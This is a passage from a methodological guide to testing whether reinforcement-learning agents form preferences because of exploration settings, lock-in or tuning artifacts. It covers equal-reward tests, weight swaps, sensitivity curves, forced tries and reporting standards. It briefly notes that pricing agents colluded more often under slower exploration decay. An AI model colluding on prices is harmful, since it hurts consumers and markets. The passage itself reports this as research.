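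Weighting can't give a reliable estimate for an option that the agent almost never tried. Suppose B's probability is 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps and its true value is again 0.5. The estimate is 0 in about 61% of logs, 1 in about 30%, and 2 or more in the rest. If the probability is zero, more data doesn't help. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the method then in effect counts the untried option's reward as 0. This makes untried options look bad when real rewards are positive, and ideal when rewards run from −1 to 0. In one of the paper's examples, a policy worth −0.7 can appear as good as one worth −0.1 because it takes untried actions 60% of the time.

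Agents that choose without randomness, such as greedy and UCB agents, give every option a probability of 0 or 1, so importance weighting can't correct their logs. Long tasks are difficult too, because the weights multiply. Ten choices with a probability of 0.5 each give a combined weight of 1,024.

Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, use logs in which exploration declines to estimate how much better the best policy in a set is than a baseline. Their confidence intervals are valid even when several policies tie for best. The method allows each option's probability of being chosen to fall as fast as 1/t^α for any α below 1, whereas the closest earlier methods for evaluating a fixed policy required α of about 1/2 or less. It therefore works with a schedule of ε = 1/t^(1/3) but not with exponential decay, which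 eventually falls faster than any such power.

### Make the options equal

If an agent still favours one option when both give the same reward, a difference in reward cannot be the reason. The investigator gives options A and B identical rewards, keeps the exploration settings unchanged, and trains 100 agents with different seeds. The investigator then turns exploration off and counts how many agents prefer each option.

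With no bias, each option should win about 50 times. The standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

so 70 wins for A is four standard deviations above the expected number. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 13,000 experiments. The 95% confidence interval for A's true winning rate runs from about 60% to 78%. Sixty wins would be much weaker evidence, since chance alone produces a split of 60 to 40 or worse in about 6% of experiments.

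This test needs many seeds. With five seeds, even a 5–0 result happens by chance 6% of the time. If A's true winning rate is 60%, an experiment with 100 seeds will probably miss the bias, and one with about 200 seeds has an 80% chance of detecting it. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to do this kind of calculation when comparing the scores of two algorithms.

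When there are many options, the investigator should decide in advance which one to test. If 15 options are equal, each should win about 7 of 100 runs. A particular option wins 12 or more only about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is above 40%. An investigator who instead tests the winner after seeing the results can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of options. The winner then needs at least 15 wins to be significant.

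Both options need the same distribution of rewards, not just the same average, because epsilon-greedy agents can favour a guaranteed reward over a gamble with the same mean. Deciding beforehand how to count ties also helps, because if both options always give a reward of 1, both estimates approach 1 and the final choice may depend on a rounding error.

An even split between the options doesn't rule out lock-in. All 100 agents could be stuck, half with A and half with B. You can check the logs to see whether each agent stopped trying the other option early on.

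The equal-options test also doesn't show whether the bias is strong enough to outweigh a real difference. To find out, the investigator can raise B's reward in small steps until the agent learns to prefer B in half the runs. If that happens when B's reward is 1.05 and A's is 1, the settings give A an advantage equal to about 5% of A's reward for training runs of that length.

### Swap the weights and the labels

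Suppose A has an exploration weight of 3, B has a weight of 1, and A comes first in the program's list of options. If A wins 70 of 100 runs, either the weight or the position could be the cause. Many programs break ties by taking the first option, so order can matter, as it did in Nie and colleagues' coin example.

Running all four combinations separates the explanations. The table shows how many of 100 runs A should win under each.

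| Heavier weight on | First in the list | If the weights are the cause | If the order is the cause | If something about A is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| A | B | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| B | A | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| B | B | 30 | 30 | 70 |

If swapping the weights changes the favourite, the weights are the cause. If the favourite follows the label or position, a fault in how the program breaks ties or orders the options may be the cause. If A wins in every row, the agent may represent A differently, for example because a neural network treats it as similar to some other good option. The weights and the order can also both have some effect.

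Patterson and colleagues recommend using the same seeds in each row, here 100, which makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose moving the heavier weight from B to A changes the favourite in 40 of the seeds. Without a real effect, about 20 should change in each direction. If 35 change towards A and 5 towards B, the result is more than four standard deviations from an even split. Patterson and colleagues also advise using separate random-number generators for the agent and its environment, because otherwise a small change to the agent can alter the random events in its environment.

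A language model trained on checked answers has no list of exploration weights to swap, so the closest equivalent is to change which method the starting model favours, for instance by briefly training it on examples, and then repeat the reinforcement learning.

### Vary the rate, the decay and the weight

If exploration caused the preference, changing how much or how the agent explores should change how often the preference appears. The investigator can vary ε, its decay rate or the exploration weight while keeping everything else fixed, and plot the share of runs that prefer A. With two equal options, the share should be about 50% at an exploration weight of 1, and raising the weight should move the share in the opposite direction from lowering it.

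Such plots are called sensitivity curves. Patterson and colleagues advise widening the range of values if the best result lies at one end, and testing more values near the peak if the curve has a sharp one. Each value needs enough runs of its own, so ten values with 100 seeds each take 1,000 runs. Jiang and colleagues did this for each exploration method on their small grid.

Changing only the decay rate changes both how much the agent explores and when. To vary the timing alone, the investigator can halve both the starting rate and the decay rate. The schedules exp(−0.0004 t) and 0.5 × exp(−0.0002 t) both produce about 2,500 exploratory picks, but the second spreads them over a longer period.

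A sweep can also show that exploration wasn't the most important setting. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that almost every setting they varied affected final performance, including the weight on the entropy bonus. One or two settings dominated in each task, but they weren't the same ones across tasks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for algorithms that mostly learn from recorded data. The learning rate was the most influential setting for every algorithm on 54 Atari games, but the results were less uniform on 57 control tasks. It therefore makes sense to vary the learning rate too and compare its effect with that of exploration.

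### Lengthen the schedule

Longer training can show whether a bias fades, but only if the agent keeps exploring. Under the schedule exp(−0.0004 t), an agent makes about 0.1 exploratory picks in total after step 25,000, however long the run continues. Extending such a run tenfold would not change a locked-in agent's preference, whereas slowing the decay tenfold would give the agent about 25,000 exploratory picks instead of 2,500.

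A preference that becomes rarer as the exploration schedule gets longer is probably a temporary bias. One that stays just as common may be lasting, or it may fade too slowly for the experiment to show. A preference can also become more common, as genuine collusion between pricing agents did when exploration declined more slowly.

Patterson and colleagues suggest checking whether the learning curve has levelled off before treating a result as final. This is a useful minimum, but a locked-in agent's curve is flat too. Stopping early is also risky. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, trained twenty agents under each of four settings to defend a simulated network. Performance was still improving under two of the settings after 2.5 million steps.

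### Start from the other option and force extra tries

Another test is to start the agent with estimates or a policy that favour B, then train it with the same settings. If the agent switches back to A, either A is better or the settings bias the agent towards it, and giving A and B equal payoffs helps to tell which. If the agent stays with B, its starting point determines the result, which is typical of lock-in.

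The most direct test for lock-in is to force the agent to try the neglected option late in training, let it learn from the results, and then let it choose freely again. In the first section's example, the agent's estimate for an option worth 1.05 stalled near 0.83, below its estimate for an option worth 1. With a step size of 0.1, 14 forced tries would raise the lower estimate above 1, and the agent would switch. Since the forced tries changed only the agent's data, the switch would show that missing data had kept it from the better option.

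Too few forced tries of B can give a false negative. After ten, the agent's estimate of B would still be about 0.97, and the agent would return to A. Fresh samples can help the investigator work out how many tries are enough. If the agent still returns to A once its estimate of B is accurate, the cause is something else, such as a novelty bonus or a real difference in value. As a control, the investigator can force the same number of tries of A in a matching run to check whether the interruption itself had any effect.

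This test doesn't show why the agent neglected the option. Bad luck and a low exploration weight can leave the same gap in the data, so the weight swap is still needed to tell them apart.

### How tuning can produce a false result

Researchers often try many exploration settings and report the best one. Patterson and colleagues point out that this overstates performance, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually high partly because of luck. Suppose 20 schedules are equally good, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each schedule is run with five seeds. The best average will be about 8 points too high, or about 11 points too high with 100 schedules.

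The same problem affects tests for a preference. If a researcher runs the equal-options test on 20 unbiased schedules, there is about a 69% chance that at least one gives a split of 60 to 40 or worse.

The basic remedy is to choose settings with one group of seeds and report results from another. Eimer and colleagues showed how much this can matter on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a simulated two-part pendulum. When they used DEHB, an automatic tuning tool, with one seed per setting, the chosen settings had an average score of 71 on the tuning seed but 341 on new seeds, where lower is better. Using five tuning seeds didn't fix this, as the scores were 79 on the tuning seeds and 465 on new ones. Simple random search with three seeds had a much smaller gap, scoring 88 on the tuning seeds and 99 on new ones.

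*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) gave each algorithm 250 tuning trials and then retrained the best settings on five separate control seeds. Retraining on several seeds protects against choosing a setting that works on only one, although five runs may still miss rare failures.

Separate seeds give a fair estimate for the chosen setting, but that setting may not be the best one. To show this uncertainty, Patterson and colleagues suggest repeatedly resampling the tuning runs, picking the best setting each time, and reporting how much the winning score varies.

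A related problem is that tuning each task separately can make a method look more generally useful than it is. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this as

average score with the best settings for each task − average score with the best single setting for all tasks

Suppose one exploration rate scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Choosing the best rate for each task gives an average of 0.85, while the best single rate gives 0.65. The difference, 0.20, is the method's sensitivity to the exploration rate. Adkins and colleagues ran variants of PPO more than 4.3 million times on five simulated robots, with entropy weights from 0.001 to 10. Several changes that improved the tuned scores also increased the sensitivity, so part of an apparent improvement may depend on retuning the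 method for each new task.

### Report the spread as well as the average

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues retrained five well-known agents 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Published comparisons had usually relied on three to ten runs. The researchers found that median scores from so few runs could make the weaker of two methods look better, and that a reliable comparison might need 50 to 100 runs. Some published gains came mostly from measuring scores differently, such as reporting the highest score during training instead of the final one.

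They recommend giving a confidence interval for every result. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing runs and measures how much their averages vary. But a confidence interval for the average doesn't show how much individual agents differ. For that, Patterson and colleagues suggest tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains, say, 90% of agents.

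The difference matters for lock-in because lock-in may affect only a minority of runs. In one task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of deep Q-networks did very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including no such failures.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. It gives steadier comparisons across many games, but it's a poor choice for studying lock-in because if 20% of agents get stuck on a bad option, it excludes all of them. Patterson and colleagues raise a similar objection to discarding failed runs. Plotting the full distribution of scores, which Agarwal and colleagues also suggest, avoids the problem.

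### What to disclose

A missing detail about exploration can change the result of a comparison. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that uses an entropy bonus, on a simulated running robot. Their first 30 runs scored lower than the published average. They then found that the original code made the agent act completely at random for the first 10,000 steps, which the paper hadn't mentioned. Adding this random phase brought the average close to the published figure. They also gave the older algorithm DDPG better settings, and it did at least as well as SAC when neither agent had the random phase.

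A report on a learned preference should therefore include:

- the exploration rule, the full schedule, any weights or bonuses, and any initial random phase
- the starting estimates, the step size and the rule for breaking ties
- how often the agent tried each option, and when
- whether exploration and learning were on during the final test
- every setting the researchers tried, how they chose among them, and which seeds they used for tuning and testing
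- the preferred option in each run, including runs that failed

Eimer and colleagues provide a checklist for the tuning details. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that researchers should state which environments they used for training and which for evaluation, and ideally keep the two separate. It also advises against relying on a single average across many tasks, because sensitivity to settings varies widely from task to task.

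Few groups have the computing power to run every test on a large model. Patterson and colleagues argue that a researcher without enough computing power should choose a smaller question rather than run too few seeds. Small tasks make thorough testing possible: Zhao's comparison of 13 exploration methods on six small tasks covered 11,648 combinations of settings, and no method did well on all six. Researchers still need to check a small-task result on the large model, but it can show which one or two tests are worth running there.
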